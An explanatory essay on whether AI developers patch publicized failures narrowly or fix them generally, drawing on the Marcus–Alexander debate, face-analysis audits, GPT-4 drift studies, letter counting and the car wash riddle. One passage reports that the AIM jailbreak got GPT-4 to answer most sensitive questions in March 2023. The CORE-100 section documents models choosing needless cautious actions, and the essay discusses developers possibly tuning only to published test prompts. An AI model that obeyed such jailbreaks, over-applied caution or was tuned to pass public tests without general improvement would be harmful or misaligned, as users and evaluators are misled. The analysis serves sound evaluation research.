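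One of the six is evidence against special treatment. In this story, a girl wants to buy Jack a top, and her friend tells her he already has one. Marcus and Davis had borrowed the story from a 1972 text, and by then it had also appeared in a widely read article, yet GPT-3 failed it in both reruns. A company patching published examples would probably have fixed this one.

### The argument between Alexander and Marcus

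Alexander saw a recurring cycle. A company releases a model, Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial, and a year or two later a bigger model does that task easily. On this view, the errors go away because the bigger models have learned more, and no one has to fix them individually.

As further support, Alexander reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, which Marcus had published in January 2020, on its successor, GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He also tried a similar example with each prompt to see whether OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand, and concluded that it had not. He was right to check this, but he doesn't print the variants, so readers cannot judge how similar they were.

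Alexander also blamed some failures on the wording of the prompts. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would count as wrong because people in New Jersey mostly speak English. Alexander replied that native speakers don't announce their fluency in English. When he made it clearer that the prompt was a reasoning problem, GPT-3 answered "English". His point about Trenton is fair, but someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the model succeeds will overestimate the model's ability.

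In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but maintained that the general problems remained, including poor physical and social reasoning and trouble keeping track of objects. He also noted that OpenAI might have added his published examples to its training data, which it kept secret. He described a new failure on a question by Davis about when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take at least nine months, because that is how long a new cow takes to be born.

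Later models can solve the old examples while critics keep finding new ones, so these positions are less opposed than they seem. Each man also chose prompts that favoured his own side, Alexander by retesting old failures and Marcus by looking for new ones. A determined critic can find failures even in a model that rarely fails, because the possible prompts are endless. The number of attempts it takes to find a failure is therefore what matters. Marcus acknowledged that with GPT-4 there might be "fewer absolute howlers per attempt", but neither he nor Alexander counted attempts.

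### The bet on image prompts

Alexander also bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to combine several details correctly by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. The best available system would get ten tries at each, and Alexander would win if three of the five prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail.

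Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history of Scott Alexander's bet on five image prompts. In June 2022 the best system got none of them right. Three months later Alexander declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen, but professional data labellers accepted only one of the five. In January 2024 they accepted two from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Google's Imagen 3 got three right that December by Alexander's count, and four in a separate test, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first try, and the judge, a writer known as Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

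The five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained on them. This is unlikely, because both companies' systems improved and the progress was gradual. A developer trying to fix only five prompts would probably have finished sooner. The best check would have been five new prompts of the same difficulty. Alexander instead tried a much harder one, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key in its beak. The model got it slightly wrong, which shows a limit on how many details it could handle but is weak evidence about whether anyone had given the original prompts special treatment.

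By 2026, Alexander has been proved right about the old examples. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2025 that models now handle the GPT-2 prompts well. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 80 GPT-3 prompts on a 2026 model, but a leading one would almost certainly fail no more than a few.

It is less clear that size was the cause. Alexander had expected the next image model to be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". Since then, developers have also trained language models to reason at length before answering and connected them to search and other tools. Marcus was also right that people would keep finding silly mistakes, as the car wash riddle of 2026 shows. But models have improved so broadly that special fixes are not needed to explain why the failures of 2020 are gone.

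### Companies an audit named and companies it did not

Research on face analysis software comes closer to a controlled comparison. In May 2017, an audit called Gender Shades tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, could tell men from women in photographs of parliamentarians. All three products did worst on women with darker skin. The auditors sent the companies the results that December and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

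*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 → 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
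| IBM | Yes | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.4 → 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% → 0.5% | 20.8 → 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% → 1.6% | 33.7 → 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested → 8.7% | Not tested → 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested → 6.6% | Not tested → 22.5 |

All the named companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others within about 190. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had products like those the named companies had a year earlier. This is consistent with public criticism speeding up repairs.

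A weakness of the comparison is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They may have been worse from the start, or they may have improved too. The researchers also didn't choose them at random. They added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos already knew about the problem.

The named companies' repairs were at least fairly general within the task. The auditors had not given anyone the photographs, so the companies could not simply train on them, though the published description was detailed enough to build a similar set. IBM built one and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident.

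In a follow-up, *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) looked at tasks that these audits had not covered. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on what appear to be 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. The second audit had already named Amazon, but no audit had examined Clarifai. The products had to identify each person's gender and estimate their age to within eight years, among other tasks.

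| Company | Error on gender | Gap on gender | Error on age | Gap on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.06% | 0.25 | 25.9% | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.25% | 0.50 | 41.6% | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 14.0% | 19.1 | 44.8% | 11.2 |

Microsoft's error on gender amounts to one misclassified photograph. Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points a year earlier. The celebrity photographs may have been easier, but such a large drop suggests that Amazon improved its product after the second audit named it. Yet both companies still had gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publish.

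The age results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Estimating age is harder than telling men from women, and nobody had measured the age gap before the first audit, so it may have shrunk too. Clarifai, which was under no pressure from auditors, had the smallest age gap, partly because its estimates were poor for every group. The strongest evidence that publicity had an effect comes from the gender task, where Clarifai's gap is similar to the gaps the other companies had before they were publicly named.

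Whether these fixes were narrow depends on which errors count as the same failure. If the products misjudged both the age and the gender of darker-skinned women because the training photos included too few of them, fixing gender alone solved only part of the problem. But if the two kinds of error had different causes, the companies may have fixed the gender errors thoroughly and left a separate problem alone.

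### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Chen and colleagues studied ChatGPT's drift by comparing dated versions of its models from March and June 2023, which few retests do. The first version of their study still misled many readers because the researchers had chosen their arithmetic questions badly. They asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that accuracy had fallen from 98% to 2%.

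In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the primality test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Testing only primes had therefore made the March version look excellent and the June version look hopeless. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither version could do the task, and that OpenAI had changed the model's behavior without reducing its ability.

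For a revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. They still found a large decline, the fall from 84% to 51% mentioned earlier, where their critics had found none. The results probably differed because Narayanan and Kapoor used only composite numbers without any factor below 30, to rule out easy answers, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same range. About 19 in 20 composite numbers in that range have a factor below 30. The March version could often find one if it worked through the steps, whereas the June version skipped them and answered in one word. Both tests were reasonable, but the conclusion depended on which numbers were used.

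Results also depend on how the programs are scored. By the study's original measure, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. According to Durner, in *ChatGPT Getting Dumber*, Simon Boehm corrected the test. In the revised paper, with the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%.

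Running the same version of a model twice shows how much of a change between versions is noise. Chen and colleagues found that the June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion questions differently from the March version. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for March and 7% for June, so most of the change between versions was real.

An average can also hide changes in both directions. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by only about 4 points, but 12% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some errors and made new ones. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that an update may worsen performance on some tasks even if most measures improve.

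Without dated versions, even a careful test is hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to an updated version. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI did offer dated versions in 2023, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it kept them for only a few months, so anyone comparing versions had to test the older one promptly. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be a bigger story than the alleged decline.

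The drift study also retested one published failure. AIM was the most popular entry in a large online collection of "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With AIM, GPT-4 directly answered 78 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 31 in June. OpenAI may have trained the model specifically against AIM, or made it harder to manipulate in general. GPT-4 also became more cautious without AIM, answering 21 of the same questions in March and 5 in June, so at least part of the change was probably general. Testing an unpublished jailbreak on both versions would have helped distinguish a specific fix from a general one.

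Unpublished prompts are also hard to keep private, since typing one into a service like the Playground can give it to the developer. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts, which let critics find the flaws but made the prompts less useful for testing later models. A tester who wants to repeat a comparison has to keep some variants unused until the next round.

A more direct test of narrow fixing would publish a random selection of failures. Suppose a tester finds 40 prompts on which a dated model reliably fails, publishes 20 at random, and keeps the rest private. Luck and general progress should help both halves equally. If the next version gets 18 of the published prompts right but only 8 of the private ones, the developer probably gave the published ones special attention, since chance would produce a gap that large in only about one test in 900. However, the published prompts would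 have to attract real notice, and a tester cannot make a prompt go viral.

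## Letter counting from strawberry to cranberry

Letter-counting failures are convenient to study because anyone can write thousands of variants and check the answers with a one-line program. The best-known example is the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" The answer is three, but for a long time chatbots often said two. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could finally answer correctly, and users quickly found that it miscounted the r's in "cranberry".

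### How a model receives a word

A language model doesn't receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a code number. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, most modern models use byte-pair encoding, a method that chooses the chunks according to how often they occur. This saves a lot of work. GPT-4o can write "The capital of Spain is Madrid" in six steps, whereas writing it letter by letter would take 25, according to Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*

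GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", as Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* The model therefore gets three numbers. To count the r's, it must have learned during training that the first chunk contains none, the second one and the third two, and then it has to add them up:

0 + 1 + 2 = 3

The token number for "berry" doesn't show that the word has a double r. The model also has to learn the spelling of a word many times, because a capital letter, a space or a bracket can change how the word is split into tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" that involve 22 different tokens in GPT-4.

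Counting letters becomes much easier if the model first writes the word out as s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y. Each letter is then normally its own token, and the model can keep a running count. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"* got the right answer this way. Others had ChatGPT run the Python command `word.count('r')`, which works because a program handles the actual characters, so the model only has to copy the word correctly.

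### What makes a word hard to count

Fu and colleagues found similar error rates for letters that occur twice within one token and letters that occur once in each of two tokens. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the model counts the tokens containing a letter, because a model that did so would fail only on the first kind. That explanation does fit the answer "two" for the number of r's in "strawberry", since two of the word's three tokens contain an r.

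The study tested eight models on counting every letter in 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but still made a mistake in 17% of the words, while most of the others failed on more than half. Word frequency made practically no difference. Repeated letters mattered most, and most models could not reliably count a letter that occurred more than twice. "Strawberry" and "cranberry" are hard for the same reason, since both have three r's.

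In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) reached a similar result with many more words, each four to ten letters long. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, and the average for seven models was 77%. Accuracy fell as words got longer and as the correct count rose, but it hardly depended on the number of tokens.

These results don't rule out tokenization as a cause of the errors. Every word in both studies reached the models as tokens, so the comparison shows only that where the words are split matters little. Models might still do much better if they received letters. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) supports this. In its experiments, models could count when the letters were separated and the model reasoned step by step, but not with ordinary tokens. However, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) note in *SubTokenTest* that models built to work without a fixed set of tokens still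 struggle with some spelling tasks.

A model may also contain the spelling information and fail to use it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models that had to give the count immediately. The right answer was one, two or three equally often, and the models did about as well as random guessing. Several answered "1" almost every time. Yet the researchers could read information about the correct count from the models' early and middle layers. Components in the last layers then made the correct answer less likely. Fixing these models might therefore not require teaching them any spelling.

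### From the 2024 meme to GPT-5.2

The strawberry question became a meme in late August 2024, when people posted screenshots of several chatbots insisting that the word has two r's. In the comments on *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader reported getting correct answers for "raspberry" and "loganberry". So similar words already gave different results before there was any sign of a repair.

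By 5 December ChatGPT could answer the question, at least in some wordings. In Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, the linguist Mark Liberman reports that it also counted letters correctly in other single words. But when he asked it to count the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, it miscounted the e's in many words and gave a total of 56. Its counts for each word added up to 55, and the right answer was 50. When asked again, ChatGPT wrote a short program and got 50.

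A reader found that the repair depended on the phrasing. ChatGPT answered correctly when asked for the "instances of the letter R" in the word, but still answered "two" when asked "How many Rs are in strawberry?" Liberman replied that if OpenAI had hard-coded the answer, it had done so in a fragile way.

Reports from late 2025 conflict. In November, Rabe and colleagues found that the leading models answered the plain question correctly, but small changes to it could still make ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini fail. Gemini, for example, failed on a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and a stray parenthesis. The failures were selected, so they don't give an error rate. A month later, Çıtak (2025) reported in *ChatGPT GPT-5.2 miscounts 'r's in strawberry* that ChatGPT, running the new GPT-5.2, still answered "two", while six rival products answered "three".

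Çıtak attributes the rivals' success to better tokenizers, even for products that used OpenAI's models. This is implausible because a model works only with the code numbers it learned in training, so a company can't simply swap its tokenizer. More likely explanations are a different model, a different system prompt or more reasoning. These differences, or luck, could also explain why the two reports disagree about ChatGPT.

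| Date | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | r's in "raspberry" and "loganberry" | r's in "strawberry" |
| December 2024 | r's in "elderberry", and in "strawberry" in one wording | r's in "cranberry" (2), and in "strawberry" in another wording (2) |
| December 2025 | Letters in "Mississippi" | r's in "strawberry" (2) and "raspberry" (2) |
| April 2026 | r's in "strawberry" | r's in "cranberry" (1 or 2) |
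| May 2026 | e's in "strawberry", on one try | e's in "strawberry" (3, should be 1), on several other tries |
| September 2026 | None reported | e's in "seventeen" (3, should be 4) |

### The announcement of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X posted "at long last" with an image of the chatbot answering two famous questions correctly. One was the strawberry question, and the other asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

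People replied with failures, including a screenshot in which ChatGPT found a single r in "cranberry". 9to5Google got correct answers to both published questions, but ChatGPT repeatedly gave one r for "cranberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 advised the reporter to walk to the car wash. It counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but then found only two in "cranberry". When the reporter questioned this, ChatGPT said it had made a "counting error".

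Although OpenAI publicised the new answers, this was a quiet fix because the company does not appear to have explained what it changed, if anything.

### Whether OpenAI hard-coded the answer

Both outlets suspected a hard-coded answer. Taken literally, this means a rule outside the model that recognises the question and supplies a prepared reply, or perhaps a line in the system prompt that states the answer. The only evidence they give is that similar questions failed. A rule should work every time on the published question, but TechRadar got the wrong advice about the car wash. This is only mild evidence against a rule, because the reporter may have worded the question differently or used a version that OpenAI had not yet updated.

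Training on a well-known example fits the reports better. OpenAI could have added the strawberry question to its training data on purpose, but a model could also have learned the answer from ordinary training text, because by 2026 many web pages explained that the word has three r's. Rabe and colleagues argue that developers did train recent models explicitly on the question. Their evidence is a set of screenshots from January 2026, which don't show whether the models learned the answer from deliberate training or from those web pages.

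In *how many e's are in strawberry?*, smileplease (2026) found a further hint by accident. The blogger meant to ask about the e's in "seventeen" but typed "strawberry", and ChatGPT repeatedly answered that the word has three e's, when it has one. A model that had memorised a link between "strawberry" and "three" would make this mistake, but so would a model that often answers "three" when asked to count letters. The evidence is weak because the blogger also got "two" on one try and the correct answer on another.

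Training can also fix letter counting much more broadly. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand words, each paired with its correct number of r's, and tested it on 7,790 other words. They did the same for the letters a and m.

| Further training | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| On r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
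| On a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| On m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training a model to count r's almost eliminated its errors on new words with r. Most of the benefit carried over to counting m's, but hardly any to counting a's. So if OpenAI had trained the model that answered in April on a varied list of words, that model would probably have answered the cranberry question correctly. The failure is therefore evidence against such broad training, but not against training on "strawberry" alone.

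The product may also have sent some requests to a stronger model. This could explain why results varied between testers, especially on the car wash question. It explains the gap between "strawberry" and "cranberry" less well, since a router that selects models by difficulty should send two almost identical questions to the same model.

Luck and selection certainly played some part. At the accuracy Uzan and Pinter measured for GPT-4o, a person who tries ten different words has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one failure:

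1 − 0.8945¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

The people who replied also had more reason to post failures than successes. Still, 9to5Google got the same wrong answer repeatedly, so a single unlucky run cannot explain the error on "cranberry". The word may have been harder for ChatGPT all along. In December 2024, ChatGPT counted two r's in "cranberry" on the same day it got "elderberry" right.

ChatGPT had most likely learned the answer to a famous question, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it, without becoming equally good at counting letters in general. A tester could have checked this by asking how many r's are in "strawberrry", which has four. A memorised answer would probably still be three. Asking repeatedly about "strawberry", "cranberry" and a few dozen similar words would have shown how much ChatGPT's accuracy differed between the famous question and its variants.

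### How far reasoning and code solve the problem

Models that reason before answering can spell a word out without being told to. Anthropic used to instruct Claude to number each letter so that it would do this. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was apparently called "Strawberry" internally.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count one character in a whole paragraph. They used 20 paragraphs of each length and gave the models five tries at each paragraph. On the shorter paragraphs, o1 succeeded every time, GPT-4o 15% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 5% of the time, even though R1 is also a reasoning model.

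Hou and colleagues tested practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as working out the final text from a record of keystrokes. GPT-4 never got this right, while GPT-5 always did. DeepSeek's R1 succeeded 94% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart never did, but R1 spelled tokens out in its reasoning and used about 100 times as many tokens on the keystroke tasks. When Hou and colleagues switched OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low reasoning effort, its success at restoring text with disguised letters fell from 47% to 20%.

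Open models tested in late 2026 show the same pattern on a related task, counting all the letters in a word. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy without reasoning fell from 97.7% for English words made of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so the number of tokens probably doesn't explain the whole decline. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, was worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning (89% correct) than without it (95%).

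Nobody seems to have published an equally large letter-counting test of the strongest commercial models of late 2026. These models would almost certainly count the r's in any ordinary English word correctly if they reasoned first or ran a program. That would be a general fix, because the method also works for words nobody has asked about before.

The method has a limit, which Dai and Fan (2026) measured in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* by asking 205 models to count long rows of identical items. The median model lost count at about 50 items, Claude Fable 5 at 317, and the best model at 627. Turning reasoning on made no difference for the median model, although it used over 200 times as many tokens. They argue that a model can note its progress through "strawberry" because the letters differ, but has nothing to attach a note to when every item is the same.

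Writing code doesn't entirely remove this limit, because the model may first have to copy the row into the program. Dai and Fan tested two models on copying, and both made mistakes after a few hundred items. Ordinary words are too short for this to matter much, but it is a reason to doubt claims that the models can now count anything.

Rabe and colleagues tried to repair the model's input instead, by adding spelling information to the internal representation of each token. In a small experimental model, this raised letter-counting accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%, and the answer for "strawberry" changed from two to three. Someone who tested only "strawberry" would have thought the repair had worked completely, but the model still failed nearly three quarters of the counting questions. The method also requires training a model from scratch, so a developer could not use it as a quick fix.

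The main weakness of relying on reasoning and code is that the product may not use them. In September 2026, a viral video showed ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" has three e's, even though it spelled the word aloud correctly. According to *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), the voice assistant described its underlying model as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that it was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. The man who made the video asked why it didn't delegate when a user kept objecting, and the employee conceded that this was a "good point".

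## Riddles and the car wash question

On 15 February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post spread to the programmers' forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). Tokens partly explain why chatbots miscount letters, but they cannot explain this failure. The question leaves out the fact that the car must be at the car wash, because every driver knows it.

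The first large test appeared four days later. Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, put the question to 53 of them without a system prompt. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose "drive" on a single try. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Another 33 never did. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs.

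Opper also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven models did better. Some respondents may have tapped a button without thinking, so the figure probably understates how well people do when the answer matters to them.

The early date makes this test unusually useful. A developer could hardly have retrained and released a model within four days, so the five reliable models almost certainly didn't learn the answer from the viral post. The results are also a rare record of success rates before any fix, although they cover models accessed through an API, not the chatbot products.

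### Right answers for the wrong reason

Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro were two of the 11 models that passed the single-run test. They argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. When Opper repeated the question ten times, Sonar gave much the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but chose walking.

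Reasoning as odd as Sonar's is easy to spot. But a model could also answer "drive" because it usually recommends driving or tends to pick the more cautious option, and that answer would look sensible. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest checking for this by asking about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that works out where the car needs to be will answer "walk", while one that answers "drive" out of habit will do so again.

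### How the answer changes with distance

Li and colleagues began with seven open models, whose exact probabilities they could read. They made each model answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, and calculated a score:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model is more likely to answer "walk" than "drive". At a score of 2, "walk" is about seven times as likely. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

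If a model understood the car wash question, distance would not change its answer, and its score would stay below zero from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance in much the same way as their preference for walking to get coffee (the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). The table shows four of the models.

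| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The purpose of the trip affects the answer but doesn't always determine it. Every model leaned more towards driving for the car wash than for the coffee shop, but Qwen3-32B still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

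GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving in all six wordings of the car wash question, so an ordinary test would score it as fully correct. But its curve had the same shape as the others. It got the right answer because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it prefer driving. In Opper's test, where it had to give its reasoning, the same model chose "drive" only once in ten runs. That test used a different wording and distance, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they are another reason to doubt that the model had understood the problem.

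### How far the failure extends

Testing whether a fix is general requires knowing which other questions belong to the failure class. Li and colleagues explored this with 500 prompts and 14 models. Each scenario combined a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement. The researchers sorted these requirements into five kinds.

| Unstated requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
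|---|---|---|
| Something must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| A step or time limit must be met | The shop must be open | 81.7% |

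The models therefore handled most unstated requirements fairly well, but did much worse on those resembling the car wash question. GPT-5.4 answered 60.6% of these correctly, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 29.4%. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy also rose from 70% to 84% as the cue became weaker.

These results roughly define the class of failures, which includes questions about trips to a petrol station or a tyre shop. A developer who trained a model only on car washes could miss these cases. In a later part of the study, the researchers asked ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving only 46% of the time.

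### Measuring selectivity

The 500 prompts included 141 rewrites in which the requirement no longer applied, as with the gift card. Most models did worse on these, which suggests that some of their correct answers elsewhere came from defaulting to the cautious answer. But the rewrites differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, so something other than the missing requirement could have caused the drop.

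For a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions that differ in a single fact. One pair changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer and the preferred answer changed with the edit. They finalized the questions before testing any model on them. In July 2026 they gave each version to ten models seven times, as a choice between two labelled options.

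Call the action that the requirement demands the careful action. Let *p*A be how often a model chooses it when the requirement applies, and *p*R how often it chooses it when the requirement is absent. The model's *selectivity* is the difference:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

A perfect model would score 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chose the careful action would get every ordinary test question right and still score 1 − 1 = 0. The figures for two well-known models and for the human judges are:

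GPT-5.4: 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61

Claude Opus 4.6: 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

Human judges: 0.965 − 0.098 ≈ 0.87

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, so it ranked first on ordinary accuracy. It ranked fourth on selectivity because in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the careful action in both versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first on selectivity with a score of 0.88 and was the only model to beat the human judges. The judges' score is somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers had used the same judgements to choose the questions.

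All ten models acted on requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so the typical error on CORE-100 was the opposite of the one that went viral. The main exception was questions of the car wash type. When the careful action was right, the models chose it in 73% of runs on these questions, compared with at least 92% on each of the other four kinds.

By July 2026 some models could reliably handle the car wash problem, at least when given two labelled options, although Li and colleagues conclude that the leading models have not solved it. In their results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes on the 16 scenarios of this type, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%. When the models had to answer in their own words in the 500-prompt test, Opus 4.6 got 81% of such questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%.

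### A prompt that looked like a fix

Li's team also tested whether they could fix the failure by telling models to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering. This instruction seems well suited to the car wash question, since one of the conditions is that the car be at the car wash.

With the instruction, the share of the 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, however, its selectivity fell by 0.04. The model chose the careful action about as often as before when that action was right, and 5 points more often when it was wrong.

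The researchers explain that GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on questions where the requirement applied. It still had some, because nearly all its remaining errors on those questions were of the car wash type, which listing the conditions should have prevented.

The two tests differ in format, grading and how the pairs were constructed, and Li and colleagues say they cannot tell which difference explains the conflicting results. A general shift towards caution doesn't explain GPT-5.4's gain on the 500 prompts, because the model improved both where the requirement applied and where it didn't. Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose by almost 7 points, but its score on questions where the requirement applied, which the instruction was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

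Of the twelve combinations of three instructions and four models, only one clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, lowered the selectivity of DeepSeek's R1 from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model chose the careful action 31 percentage points more often when there was no reason to. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions where the requirement applied, so anyone who tested only those would have thought the instruction harmless.

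The same applies to any fix for a viral failure. As an invented example, suppose a developer repairs the car wash answer and a tester then runs three sets of 20 questions. The model says "drive" in all 20 runs of the trigger prompt and for all 20 variants about washing a car. The variant gap is zero, which looks like a general fix. But the model also says "drive" for 15 of 20 questions about errands to a car wash that don't require a car. Its selectivity on the variants is

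20/20 − 15/20 = 0.25

and the fix has mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. A tester can discover this only by including questions to which the old, embarrassing answer is correct.

Grading can also hide the problem. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark a sample of answers and gave it the same notes about the requirement for both versions of each question. When the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors.

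### Instructions that work only on their own

An instruction that works in a short test can also be useless in a real product. Jo, who develops InterviewMate, a job interview coaching tool, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away 20 times under each of six system prompts.

| System prompt | "Drive" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 |
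| Role and a four-step method | 17 |
| Role, method and facts | 19 |
| Role, method, facts and further background | 20 |

The four-step method, taken from interview training, required the model to state the situation, task, action and result, in that order. All 17 correct answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. Writing down the goal first therefore helped much more than the information that the car was in the driveway.

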